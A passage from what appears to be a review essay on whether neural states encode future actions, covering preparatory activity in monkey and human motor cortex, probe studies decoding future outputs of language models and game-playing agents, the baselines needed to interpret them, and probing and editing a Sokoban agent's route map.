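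This result explains how a researcher can decode a reach from activity that the muscles do not yet respond to. It fits the initial-condition hypothesis well, since the activity affects the muscles only through later states of the cortex. But it is also consistent with the brain storing an instruction for later use, because such an instruction must not affect the muscles before the go signal either.

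Other mechanisms may also prevent early movement. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* allows that a small group of inhibitory neurons, which the recordings could have missed, might block the output. In humans, the threshold view predicts that the motor system becomes easier to excite during preparation, but *Selective Suppression of Local Interneuron Circuits in Human Motor Cortex* notes that many magnetic stimulation studies found it becomes harder to excite. Researchers first interpreted this as a way of holding back movement.

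Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on *Cortical activity in the null space*, argued that the output-null account appears to contradict some earlier findings. The account may also not apply to all movements. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* presents evidence against it in the cortical area that guides the eyes as they follow a moving object. For quick jumps of the eyes, a switch in the brainstem prevents preparatory activity from causing movement too early.

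### Reaches with little time to prepare

An imposed delay is artificial, and activity during it might come from waiting instead of preparing. Lara, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) compared three ways of starting the same reaches in *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex*. Two monkeys reached for eight targets after a delay and a go signal, at a time of their own choosing, or as soon as a target appeared and began to move towards the edge of the screen. When the monkeys chose the time, waiting earned them more juice, and they waited a little under a second on average. They started towards the moving targets after about 0.2 seconds, which was faster than they responded to the go signal when they had been able to prepare during the delay.

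Earlier work had shown that activity during a delay and activity during movement use different directions in the space of population states. Lara and colleagues identified these directions from the delayed reaches and then looked for activity along them in the other two conditions. The preparatory pattern appeared before all three kinds of reach and was similar across them for each target. In the rapid reaches, it preceded the movement pattern by only a few tens of milliseconds.

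In trials where the monkeys chose when to reach, preparatory activity grew until the movement began. This is evidence against the idea that the activity holds the arm back, because it should then have faded as the reach approached. Lara and colleagues conclude that the activity probably initializes the networks that produce motor commands, and that preparation need not involve slow, high-level planning.

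The speed of the process is good evidence against slow deliberation, but it doesn't rule out representation, since a brain could encode a target's direction within a few tens of milliseconds. The similarity across the three conditions doesn't rule it out either, because the target's direction and the path of the hand were almost the same in each. The shared state could encode the target or the reach, or be a suitable starting point for the dynamics.

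### Preparation as control

The initial-condition hypothesis does not explain how the brain reaches the right starting state. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin, 2021) treats this as a problem in control theory. Its model has 200 neurons that drive a two-jointed arm in eight directions. During preparation, an outside input steers the neurons towards a good starting state, and removing that input starts the movement.

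Not every deviation from the intended starting state matters. In the simplified linear case, a deviation $\delta$ causes an error of $CA^k\delta$ in the forces at the arm's joints $k$ steps into the movement. The total squared error is

$$\sum_k \lVert CA^k\delta \rVert^2.$$

Each term of the sum applies one horizon's exact linear probe to the deviation. Kao and colleagues use a continuous-time version of this sum, the *prospective motor error*, the error that would follow if the movement began at that moment. In their model, only about eight directions of deviation have much effect on it, so the same movement results from many different starting states.

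The best controller reduces the prospective error as quickly as it can without using very large inputs. In the linear case, its input is a constant plus $K\delta$, where $K$ is a fixed matrix of weights. This feedback prepares a usable reach in about 50 milliseconds, whereas a constant input alone takes roughly as long as the movement. The feedback also makes preparatory and movement activity lie along different directions, as they do in monkeys. Kao and colleagues suggest that a loop between the cortex and the thalamus could supply the feedback.

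They describe this process as using an implicit *forward model*, a mechanism that predicts the consequences of a state or command. The matrix $K$ depends on how deviations would affect the whole movement, so the loop corrects each deviation according to its later effects. Prediction therefore has a limited role in this account, because the loop, which is separate from the muscles, uses the preparatory state in a way that depends on the future movement. But $K$ is only a set of weights, and the loop never computes a predicted movement. In this respect it resembles the linkage of the Watt governor, which works because an engineer chose its proportions with the engine's behaviour in mind. That the brain contains such a loop is also still a hypothesis.

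### Inputs during the movement

Several findings suggest that outside input continues to shape activity in the motor cortex during a movement, contrary to the strong form of the initial-condition hypothesis, which treats the motor cortex as nearly a closed system once the movement begins. In *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models*, Schimel, Kao and Hennequin (2024) cite experiments on mice in which the motor cortex needed input from the thalamus throughout a movement. They also show that a model network can produce the same reaches without preparation if it receives suitable inputs during the movement.

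A controller was then free to choose when to send its inputs, with a penalty for strong ones. It still sent inputs before the go signal, because preparation let the arm arrive sooner and required less input overall. With delays longer than 300 milliseconds, the inputs before the go signal had about 1.3 times the energy of those after it. The most efficient strategy in this model therefore used both an initial condition and continuing input.

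*Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from two people who had lost control of their hands after spinal injuries. They moved a cursor on a screen by attempting to move a finger or thumb while a computer decoded their brain activity. The experimenters varied how far the cursor moved for a given level of activity, so that some movements lasted well under a second and others about two seconds.

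Short and long movements in the same direction began from similar states of the motor cortex. During a long movement, the neural state changed quickly at first, then slowed by about 93% and stayed nearly still until the cursor reached the target. Yin and colleagues infer that inputs from other brain areas sustained the activity. A decoder that read only the initial state could probably predict the movement's direction but would have little information about its duration.

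This is weaker evidence about natural reaching because the participants watched the cursor and could respond to it, and because a brain-machine interface is slower and less precise than a healthy arm. In the short movements, Yin and colleagues found the same kind of rotation as in monkeys, so they allow that the motor cortex may operate almost without outside input during a fast reach.

Preparatory activity in motor cortex could also correlate with the upcoming reach while contributing little to it, if another brain area holds the plan and guides motor cortex throughout the movement.

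### What the case can show about other systems

Both sides of the dispute still use their own vocabulary. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited*, a 2026 paper on theories of movement, describes preparatory activity as the specification of movement parameters. It cites the output-null findings and supports its description with correlations between the activity and the direction, distance and speed of the coming movement, though such correlations would be expected on either view. By contrast, *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes a shift in the field from the tuning of single neurons to the dynamics of populations.

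In the motor cortex, then, researchers can decode a coming action from a state that a well-supported explanation treats mainly as an initial condition. This example is less certain than the pendulum because the explanation may be incomplete and does not rule out representation. The explanation also may not apply to the rest of the brain. Churchland and colleagues did not record from the front part of the premotor cortex, where activity seems more closely tied to what the monkey sees, and they think it plausible that some neurons represent the target's position.

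The reaches in the 2010 experiments were also short, lasting about 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, and the monkeys had practised them many times. How a brain prepares such a movement is poor evidence about how a person plans a journey or how a language model arrives at a rhyme several words later.

Researchers could apply the regression from 2010 to an artificial network to test whether its present activations fit its later activations better than they fit a description of its future action. The result would need careful interpretation because the dynamics of a nearly linear network carry information forward, so later activations would describe the present state well even if that state also represented the action. Unlike with a brain, an experimenter can change a single activation in an artificial network and run exactly the same case again.

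## Probing studies and their baselines

Every published probe falls short of the perfect decoder that exists for a language model's greedy output. A probe's score means little without a *baseline*, the score of a predictor that lacks whatever the probe might have found. That predictor can guess at random, use a table of word frequencies, or read the prompt and ignore the network's activations, and these options set very different standards for the probe.

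### What decoders have recovered

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the upcoming text they could read from a single vector inside GPT-J-6B, a language model with 28 layers. They took the vector at the last token of a passage of ordinary text and used it to try to predict the next four tokens that GPT-J would generate under greedy decoding. The first is easy to predict because GPT-J already computes it at that position. Predicting the other three tests whether the vector also contains information about later tokens. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New", and the question is whether "York" can also be predicted from the vector at "in".

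Pal and colleagues fitted two kinds of linear probe to 100,000 examples. One scores every token in the vocabulary directly. The other predicts the final layer's vector at the later position and passes it through GPT-J's output layer. They also copied the probed vector into a run of GPT-J on unrelated text and let the model continue from there. This worked best when they replaced the unrelated text with a *soft prompt*, ten input vectors trained to make the model produce the original continuation.

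For the token after the next one, the soft prompt reached about 48% accuracy in the middle layers. A baseline built from counts of adjacent tokens in 900,000 documents reached 20.1%. At layer 14, where the soft prompt did best, both linear probes reached about 25%, only about five points above the baseline.

The soft prompt scores higher partly because its decoder does more computation. The upper layers of GPT-J process the copied vector, and as Pal and colleagues define the method, the run also receives the intermediate tokens, so it has "New" before predicting "York". This is close to running the system forward. The test cases may also have been easy, because they came only from places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token. Still, the soft prompt did more than complete familiar names, since it scored 44% on names that span several tokens, slightly below its overall accuracy.

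Dong and colleagues tried to predict much further ahead, targeting properties of a whole answer. Their six targets were the answer's length, its number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining its reasons, whether that choice would be correct, and whether the model would judge a factual statement correctly. They recorded the activations of eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at the end of the prompt and tried small nonlinear probes on every layer. In models tuned to follow instructions, predicted and actual lengths correlated strongly. On the last four targets, the probes beat random guessing, which is right 25% of the time for four animals, 20% for five options and 50% for the two yes-or-no questions.

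To rule out trivial successes, Dong and colleagues wanted targets that the first token of the answer would not reveal. If a model answers yes or no in the language of the prompt, for example, a probe that detects French can distinguish "oui" from "yes" without any information about the rest of the answer. Dong and colleagues therefore told the models in the multiple-choice task to explain before choosing.

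However, the researchers also added answers cut off several tokens before the animal or the option appeared, so some of the recorded states come from the middle of an answer, much closer to the target than the prompt is. In a separate analysis of two tasks, accuracy was high at the start of the answer, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, so the later states do not explain all of the success.

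Random guessing is also a low standard for these targets, since the wording of a prompt reveals much about the answer. A question about why oceans matter invites a longer answer than a request for a date, so a program that checked the prompt for a few words might predict length quite well. The multiple-choice result is harder to explain this way. A probe with a few dozen units cannot answer common-sense questions by itself, so if it predicts the chosen option from the prompt's activations, the model has probably worked out much of its answer before it writes its explanation.

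Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode a model's next paragraph from its activations at the blank line before it. They used texts of several paragraphs generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A linear map turned the activations into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which a separate program, SONAR, expanded into a paragraph. A second decoder, which needed no fitting, copied the activations into a run of the same model with an otherwise empty prompt and had the model continue from there.

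They scored each decoded paragraph by its cosine similarity to the real one, after converting both into vectors. Identical texts score 1.

| What the predictor receives | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| An empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations, copied into a run with an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations, through the linear map | 0.55 |
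| All of the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the blank line were thus about as useful as the paragraph's first five tokens. They revealed more about the subject than the details. A language model judged 76% of the linear map's paragraphs to be in at least a related subject area, but found moderately detailed agreement in only 3%. The results were weaker still when Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of the entire text from the end of the prompt.

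The study lacks a comparison with a predictor that reads only the previous paragraph. Such a predictor could often name the subject of the next paragraph, because a text about volcanoes will probably go on being about volcanoes. One of the study's smaller experiments partly fills this gap. It used texts that switched abruptly between two topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and copied activations from Gemma-2-9B at each token around the switch. The resulting text had an average similarity to the second topic of 0.12 when the activations came from before the blank line between the topics, 0.48 when they came from the blank line and 0.65 when they came from after it.

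Continuity of subject cannot explain the jump at the blank line, but there is a simpler explanation than planning. If the prompt named both topics in order, as it did in a related experiment, the model only had to look up the second one when it reached the break. The low figure before the break shows that this decoder did not recover the second topic there, although those activations came from the same prompt and could in principle have revealed it.

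*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* decodes sequences of moves by GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that receives a maze as text and reasons in words before it moves. The experimenters recorded the vectors at three tokens just before the reasoning and three just after it. They fitted small transformers to 3,000 runs to predict the next ten moves, and counted a prediction of $N$ moves as correct only if all $N$ were right.

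Their best decoder predicted the first move with 41.5% accuracy from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions, with 7.3% correct at five moves and 3.8% at seven. Random guesses among four moves would be right 25% of the time for one move and 0.1% for five. The experimenters suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout of the maze towards the next move.

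A decoder could beat random guessing here without finding a plan. In an open grid, often only two of the four moves lead towards the goal, and agents tend to keep going in the same direction. Suppose the agent repeats its last move 70% of the time, and a decoder gets the first move right half the time and predicts that same move for the other four. The decoder would get all five moves right in about 12% of runs, more than the 7.3% in the experiment.

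The experimenters also recovered a rough map of the maze from the activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The map was about 75% accurate before the reasoning and 60% after it. A decoder might therefore work out several moves from the map, which would explain why longer sequences were easier to decode before the reasoning.

A nonlinear decoder that read three vectors from one layer of GPT-OSS-20B missed the model's first move a third of the time. This error rate is higher than one might expect, because the probability of the chosen move approaches 1 once the model has finished reasoning, so its complete state almost determines that move.

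### The case for decodability as evidence

Pochinkov and colleagues reason that a model presumably needs some information about upcoming text to stay on topic for a whole paragraph. If decoders with access to the model's activations predict the paragraph better than decoders without access, the activations contain such information.

Dong and colleagues found that their probes gained little from having more than about 8 to 32 hidden units, depending on the target, so the information must be in a fairly accessible form. Probes fitted to one dataset also worked on another, though less accurately. The animal in a story and the answer to a multiple-choice question were most decodable in later layers, which suggests that the model computes them rather than carrying them over from the words of the prompt.

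The grid-world researchers make a similar point by comparing decoders with one, two and four layers. They argue that if the decoder were solving the maze itself, the largest one should do best. Instead, the two-layer decoder did best overall.

The argument from small probes is persuasive because determinism does not guarantee that a small decoder will work. Transfer between datasets is weaker evidence because cues in the wording can also transfer. For example, open-ended questions tend to get long answers in any dataset. The comparison of decoder sizes is inconclusive because the largest decoder may have overfitted with only 3,000 training runs.

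Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers and to name the animal in advance. The models did far worse than the probes, and those without instruction tuning were sometimes no better than chance. Dong and colleagues conclude that models hold more planning information than they can express. But the same gap would appear if an outside decoder could recover information that the models did not reuse for other purposes, such as predicting their own answers.

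### Ordinary text, eight tokens ahead

Ma and Rui provide the most direct test of whether a deterministic model's future outputs are generally linearly decodable, which they ran as a check on their study of rhyming couplets. They had one model each from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families greedily continue 1,200 passages of ordinary text, and fitted a separate linear probe for each layer and each distance ahead. A probe succeeded if the correct token was among its top five predictions. The baseline used only the frequency of each token in the models' output.

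Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, it was indistinguishable from the baseline at every layer of all three models. With about 21,000 test tokens, the margin of error was only about half a percentage point.

The models used greedy decoding, so the token eight places later was decodable in principle, but linear probes predicted it no better than word counts did. The doubling map's later outputs are also determined by its current state but hard to decode linearly, and Ma and Rui's result suggests that this is normal in large language models.

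The result is limited mainly because Ma and Rui fitted the probes to only 1,000 passages. If these were as long as the test passages, they supplied roughly 100,000 tokens, many of them from the same few sentences. A linear probe that scores every token in the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-70B has about a billion weights, so more data might reveal a linear signal that these probes missed. But 1,000 examples can be enough for some tasks. Probes trained on 1,000 couplets predicted rhymes about eight tokens ahead far better, although there are fewer possible rhymes to choose from.

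Predicting the exact future token was also a demanding target. Coarse features of the future text, such as its subject, may stay linearly decodable further ahead than individual tokens do. For example, a vector may indicate that the text will still be about volcanoes in eight tokens without indicating whether the eighth token is "the" or "lava". This would reconcile Ma and Rui's result with that of the paragraph decoder, which recovered subjects much better than details.

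### Random labels

A flexible probe can score well by memorizing. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed the *control task* to check for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. The labels are random, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's label. Testing on held-out text does not reveal this memorization, because the same words recur there. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with low selectivity may be relying on memorization.

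Sion used a related check in an experiment on symbolic mazes. Each maze offers two opening moves that lead along separate branches, and Gemma-4-31B has to name the better move. Sion's probe tried to identify the second state on the branch that the model did not choose. The mazes came in pairs, and the probe had to be right on both. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, the same as the best of three probes fitted to shuffled targets. Independent random guesses among six candidate states would succeed on 2.8%.

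Random labels test the probe but don't address the argument from determinism. The pendulum's probe would pass such a test easily, because its two weights could not fit a long list of random labels. One would therefore expect high selectivity from a smooth initial condition as well as from a representation.

### What the input already gives away

A more demanding baseline predicts the same target from the network's input. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* used this kind of baseline with several agents trained to play Sokoban. The target was the agent's next five moves, again with credit only if all five were right. The baseline predictor received the board and the agent's current move, and a second predictor also received information from inside the agent. Both were nonlinear networks trained on up to 50,000 moves and tested on 10,000.

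One of the agents, MuZero, plans explicitly by searching through possible moves in a learned model of the game. Given only the board and the current move, the predictor got all five of MuZero's next moves right 40% of the time. When it also received the line of play that MuZero had explored most often, it got them right 87% of the time. Random guessing among four directions would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so the board and current move alone account for nearly half of the second predictor's improvement over chance. The grid-world study's comparison with random guessing cannot separate the contribution of this kind of information from that of the agent's planning.

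Sion included a comparable baseline for the mazes. The baseline used seven simple features of the prompt's text and the letter the model chose, without tracing any paths. It was right on 19.5% of the pairs, almost ten times as many as the probe.

The probe's low score is uninformative about Gemma, because Sion later found that this type of probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly. Simpler linear probes, however, read the model's own choice with 97% to 100% accuracy. The baseline's score is more instructive, because if a better probe had scored 19% and Sion had compared it only with the chance level of 2.8%, the result would have looked like strong evidence that the model represents the path it rejects.

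Sion's first version of the task had an even simpler shortcut. The target was the final state of the unchosen branch. In all 300 trial mazes this was the state with the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could find it by looking for the smallest number.

### Decoding by elimination

Sion next improved the probe's information about the candidate states by giving it the vectors that Gemma computes as it reads each state's label. Accuracy on pairs rose to 68.8%. But each maze had only two states at the relevant depth, one on each branch, so a decoder that identifies the state on the chosen branch can infer the other without any information about the unchosen branch. A control that did this scored 81.8%.

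Probes for future actions face a similar problem, since a probe that detects the corridor agent's green light also predicts its left turn.

To block decoding by elimination, Sion built matched pairs of mazes. The two mazes in each pair had the same best move, the same candidate states and bitwise identical vectors for the two candidate labels, but differed in which of two states on the unchosen branch led to a reward. A decoder that uses only the model's choice and the label vectors has to give the same answer for both mazes, so it can be right in at most half of them. A decoder that does better has to use information from the model's activations just before the answer.

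The probe was right in 52.1% of these mazes (p = 0.18). A decoder without relevant information would do at least this well about 18% of the time. This time, however, the probe worked on other targets. It identified a state on the chosen branch from among twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy, and identified which state on that branch led onward with 75.6% accuracy.

This failure is therefore better evidence than the first, but it does not show that the information is absent. The 95% interval runs from 48.0% to 55.7%, so a small effect is possible, and Sion presents the result as exploratory. When the differing rules came earlier in the prompt, so that the label vectors could differ too, accuracy rose to 70.3%. Some information about the unchosen branch was decodable from the label vectors and the final activations together.

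Matched pairs can also mislead if researchers assume the wrong chance level. Sion originally expected a decoder without information to be right on both members of a pair 25% of the time. But the correct answers in a pair are always opposite, so an uninformed decoder that always gives opposite answers is right on both half the time. A simulation of such a decoder passed the original test every time, and Sion changed the analysis before recording the activations.

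### Systems that do not plan

Another way to interpret a probe's score is to apply the same method to a system that presumably has no plan. The Sokoban experiments included IMPALA, an agent that does no search and, in the version used, has no memory from one move to the next. It also shows no planning-like behaviour, such as playing better with more time to compute. Adding its internal activations still moderately improved the prediction of its next five moves.

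IMPALA's activations are a function of the board, so they cannot contain any information about its moves that the board lacks. They must have helped because they present the information in a form that is easier for a predictor to learn from. The activations of DRC, a recurrent agent whose behaviour does suggest planning, also improved prediction moderately. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* leaves open whether DRC's activations contain plans or are merely easier to learn from. The gain from IMPALA's activations makes the second explanation plausible for DRC too, and shows that a probe can beat an input baseline without finding a plan.

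The experimenters then tried something close to the unrestricted decoder. They trained a model of the game, ran DRC and IMPALA in it for five moves, and gave the result to the predictor. The predictions were better than those from MuZero's plans, though IMPALA does not plan.

When the experimenters made the model of the game inaccurate, predictions of moves from simulation generally lost more accuracy than predictions from explicit plans. A simulated agent may behave oddly on boards that the faulty model produces, whereas a plan still records the moves the agent was considering. MuZero's plan is also an imperfect predictor regardless of the decoder, because the agent searches again at every move and can change its plan.

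For language models, one could change the training instead. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each token partly to reduce errors at later tokens, which use its keys and values. A model can therefore learn to compute something at one token only because it helps at later ones, which Wu, Morris and Levine called *pre-caching* in 2024. They contrasted this with *breadcrumbs*, features that a model computes for the next token and that happen to help with later tokens too.

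To separate the two, they used *myopic* training, which stops errors at later tokens from adjusting earlier computations. If a myopic model predicts text as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary model gained little from preparing ahead. A myopic model would also be a good baseline for probes, because any future token that a linear probe can read in it is decodable even though training gave the model no incentive to prepare for that token. A higher probe score in the ordinary model would suggest preparation, though the model could be preparing any useful intermediate result, not necessarily a plan.

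An untrained network would be a simpler comparison, but neither Pal and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues include one. A good test would run the same prompts through the untrained model and use a probe to predict the trained model's output from its activations, since predicting the untrained model's own gibberish would not be very informative. The injectivity theorem and the results on random networks suggest the probe could succeed to some degree.

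A probe on an untrained model would probably predict the length of an answer better than random guessing, since length depends partly on a few words in the question. It would probably do much worse at predicting the answers to multiple-choice questions. The difference between the trained and untrained models' probe scores would estimate how much of the information is linearly decodable because of training.

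### Which comparison answers which version of the argument

The weakest version of the argument, that later outputs are decodable in principle, is true whether a probe succeeds or fails, so baselines are irrelevant to it. The doubling map and the three-bit register are counterexamples to the strong version, that determinism makes future outputs linearly decodable. Ma and Rui's probes on ordinary text are the best evidence that the strong version also fails in practice.

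Most disputes concern an intermediate claim, that a particular probe succeeded for a reason that requires no plan. Each possible reason needs to be tested with its own comparison.

| Possible reason for the probe's success | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The probe memorized its examples | Random or shuffled labels |
| The output is common or repetitive | Token frequencies, or a guess that the last move will recur |
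| The input gives the answer away | A predictor that reads only the prompt or the board |
| The probe detects something else and infers the target | Matched cases in which only the target changes |
| The activations are just a convenient description of the input | An agent that does not plan, or an untrained network |
| The information serves the next token and happens to help later | A model with myopic training |

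By these standards, probes alone still provide only weak evidence that language models plan. Dong and colleagues and the grid-world study compare their scores mainly with random guessing, and Pochinkov and colleagues never test a predictor that reads only the previous paragraph. The easiest improvement would be to train a text classifier on the same prompts and report its score beside the probe's. MuZero's plans predict its future actions much better than the board does, but the experimenters already knew where the agent kept its plan.

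A probe that passed every comparison in the table would show that training had made information about the future accessible. The same could be true of preparatory activity in the motor cortex. Practice has presumably shaped that activity to produce good reaches, but it may still be only an initial condition.

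## Tests of horizon-invariant and abstract encoding

If a network stores a future action in a form that stays the same over time, a probe that decodes the action shortly before it happens should also decode it much earlier. Researchers can test this by fitting a probe at one horizon and applying it unchanged at another.

### The horizon-transfer test

We can record the agent's state at several distances before a single event, such as the corridor agent's turn at the junction. We then fit a linear probe to the states $j$ steps before the turn and apply the same weights to the states $k$ steps before it. In the table of scores for all pairs of $j$ and $k$, the diagonal contains the ordinary held-out scores, and the other entries show how well each probe transfers to other distances.

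The test needs a single event as its target because a probe with fixed weights makes only one prediction for each state. If an agent is about to move left and then up, that prediction cannot be right for both moves. If the target is a running sequence of outputs, a probe can score perfectly at every horizon only if the same output repeats.

For the point that rotates by 30 degrees per step, the exact probe at horizon $k$ has weights $(\cos 30k^\circ, -\sin 30k^\circ)$. If the states lie evenly around the circle, the two coordinates vary equally and do not correlate with each other. The correlation between the reading of the probe fitted at horizon $j$ and the output $k$ steps later is then

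$$\cos 30j^\circ \cos 30k^\circ + \sin 30j^\circ \sin 30k^\circ = \cos\big(30(k-j)^\circ\big).$$

| Probe fitted at | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $j=0$ | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| $j=1$ | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| $j=3$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |
| $j=6$ | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who fitted a new probe at each horizon would see only perfect scores. The transfer scores show that the reading direction changes with the horizon. The probe for the present output is useless for predicting the output three steps ahead, and at six steps it always gives the opposite of the right answer. A plan stored in a fixed form would give a score of 1 in every cell until the agent carried it out.

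A probe fitted at one horizon can miss a code that persists across horizons. Just before the turn, for example, the agent's memory may contain strong signals that start the movement. The probe will put much of its weight on these signals, which are absent earlier, so it may transfer badly even if a weaker component has encoded "left" all along. A safer test fits one probe to pooled states from several distances and evaluates it at a distance left out of the fit. For the rotating point, a probe fitted to all twelve steps of a full turn has weights of zero because the directions cancel.

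### Passing without a plan and failing with one

Suppose two carts of equal mass roll towards each other on a frictionless track and lock together when they meet. Momentum is conserved, so the joined carts move at the average of their earlier velocities. A probe with a weight of one half on each velocity predicts the final velocity exactly, whether the collision is a tenth of a second or a minute away. The probe therefore passes the horizon-transfer test, even though carts don't plan. The corridor agent can also pass just by remembering the green light until it reaches the junction.

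Suppose an agent keeps a list of its upcoming actions. At each step it carries out the first one, and the others move up one place, as the binary digits do in the doubling map. The action $k$ steps away is in place $k+1$, so a probe fitted at horizon $j$ reads place $j+1$, which holds the wrong action when the probe is tested at any other horizon. If there are two equally common actions and each action in the list is independent of the others, accuracy in the table is 100% on the diagonal and 50% everywhere else.

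This list fails the test, even though it looks much more like a stored plan than the rotating point does. Each coming action has its own entry, and changing one entry changes one later action. Finding such a list would not prove that a system plans either, because the doubling map has one when its state is written in binary.

In any linear system, multiplying the weights for one horizon by the matrix $A$ gives the weights for the next. The weights therefore change in an orderly way for both the list and the rotation, so we can't tell the two apart by how the weights change.

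| System | Does one probe work at every horizon? | Does the system seem to store a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating point | No | No |
| Carts that lock together | Yes | No |
| Agent that remembers the light | Yes | Not necessarily |
| List of actions that moves up each step | No | Possibly |
| Agent that stores "left" until the turn | Yes | Possibly |

A pass therefore counts against the explanation that the probe reads an initial condition whose form keeps changing, but not against a remembered input or a conserved quantity. A fail counts against a fixed code, but not against a list or a countdown. The strength of the evidence from either result depends on which alternatives are plausible. If a plan would pass 60% of the time and the alternatives 30%, a pass doubles the odds in favour of a plan and a fail cuts them by a little under half. If the main alternative is a remembered input, a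 pass provides almost no evidence for a plan, because a remembered input would also pass.

### Sokoban moves indexed by delay and by place

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studies a DRC agent that is well suited to comparing two ways of encoding future actions. The agent plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board. It has no built-in model of the game or search procedure, and it solved 97.3% of new levels after 250 million moves of training. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers in memory for every square and updates them three times before each move.

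In a supplementary experiment, the experimenters tested whether the agent encodes its future actions by delay, training linear probes to predict its action one to ten steps ahead. Each probe took a layer's whole memory as input and had 10,240 weights, but these probes did only slightly better than probes given the board. The trained agent always takes its highest-scoring action, so its complete memory and the board together determine all ten actions. Like Ma and Rui's result for ordinary text, this is evidence from a trained network against the strong form of the argument from determinism.

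In their main analysis, the experimenters looked for future moves indexed by square. They trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either answer could also be "never". For each square, a probe read only that square's 32 numbers, and it used the same 160 weights for every square on the board. The experimenters fitted the probes to 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

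Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would have high accuracy. The experimenters therefore used the F1 score instead of accuracy. It is high for an answer only if the probe finds most of its cases and is usually right when it gives that answer. The figures below are the published scores averaged over the five possible answers, with ranges across the three layers.

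| Target | Squares the probe reads | Probe on the agent's memory | Probe on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent will enter the square | That square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| How the agent will enter the square | 3 by 3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| How a box will leave the square | That square | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| How a box will leave the square | 3 by 3 patch | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

Single-square probes did somewhat worse at predicting the direction in which the agent would leave a square. The experimenters expected this, because the agent pushes a box by moving onto the box's square.

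The board is a weak baseline. A linear probe that sees one square or a small patch of the board cannot find a route through the level, so the comparison mainly shows that the agent has computed a route and encoded it in a form that a linear probe can decode. A nonlinear predictor given the whole board would be a harder test.

The place code also explains why the probes for delayed actions did badly. To find the action five steps ahead from a map of directions, a decoder would have to start at the agent's square and follow the path for five squares, which a weighted sum cannot do. The memory may also contain several paths, and the experimenters note that it is usually unclear which one the agent will follow.

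One probe is used to predict the agent's next visit to a square, whether that visit is two moves away or twenty. A researcher who tested only for actions at fixed delays would have wrongly concluded that the agent does not linearly encode its future moves. Using one probe this way resembles the horizon-transfer test with all distances included in the fit, though a good overall score could still hide worse predictions for distant moves.

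The same targets do not work in every game. In Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, the experimenters found little sign of a code for how the agent would next enter each square. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares it would visit in the next 16 moves, a result they describe as preliminary. Trying several targets also makes it more likely that one will work by luck.

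### Thinking steps and interventions

DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before starting. The experimenters imposed five such thinking steps at the start of each of 1,000 games and decoded the agent's map of future moves after each of the 15 memory updates. The map became steadily more accurate at predicting the agent's later moves.

This alone is weak evidence of planning, because many processes become easier to predict as they approach their outcome. A ball rolling along a ridge is easier to predict once it has started to fall to one side. A more informative experiment used levels in which the agent starts beside a box at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing this box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking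 steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long and three when it was 14.

The decoded maps suggest why. In examples with the longest corridors, the first map showed the agent stepping straight into the nearby box. During the thinking steps, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor to the entrance, and the map then changed to show the agent pushing the box out of the way. An initial condition that merely led to the right move would probably not produce these intermediate stages.

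To test whether the agent uses the map, the experimenters edited it. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added a probe's weights for "never" to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and the probe's weights for a direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

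| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, probably because almost any large disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. Their success rate on the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Edits without the "never" part worked less often, especially for the agent's own route, so part of the effect may come from marking squares as unusable.

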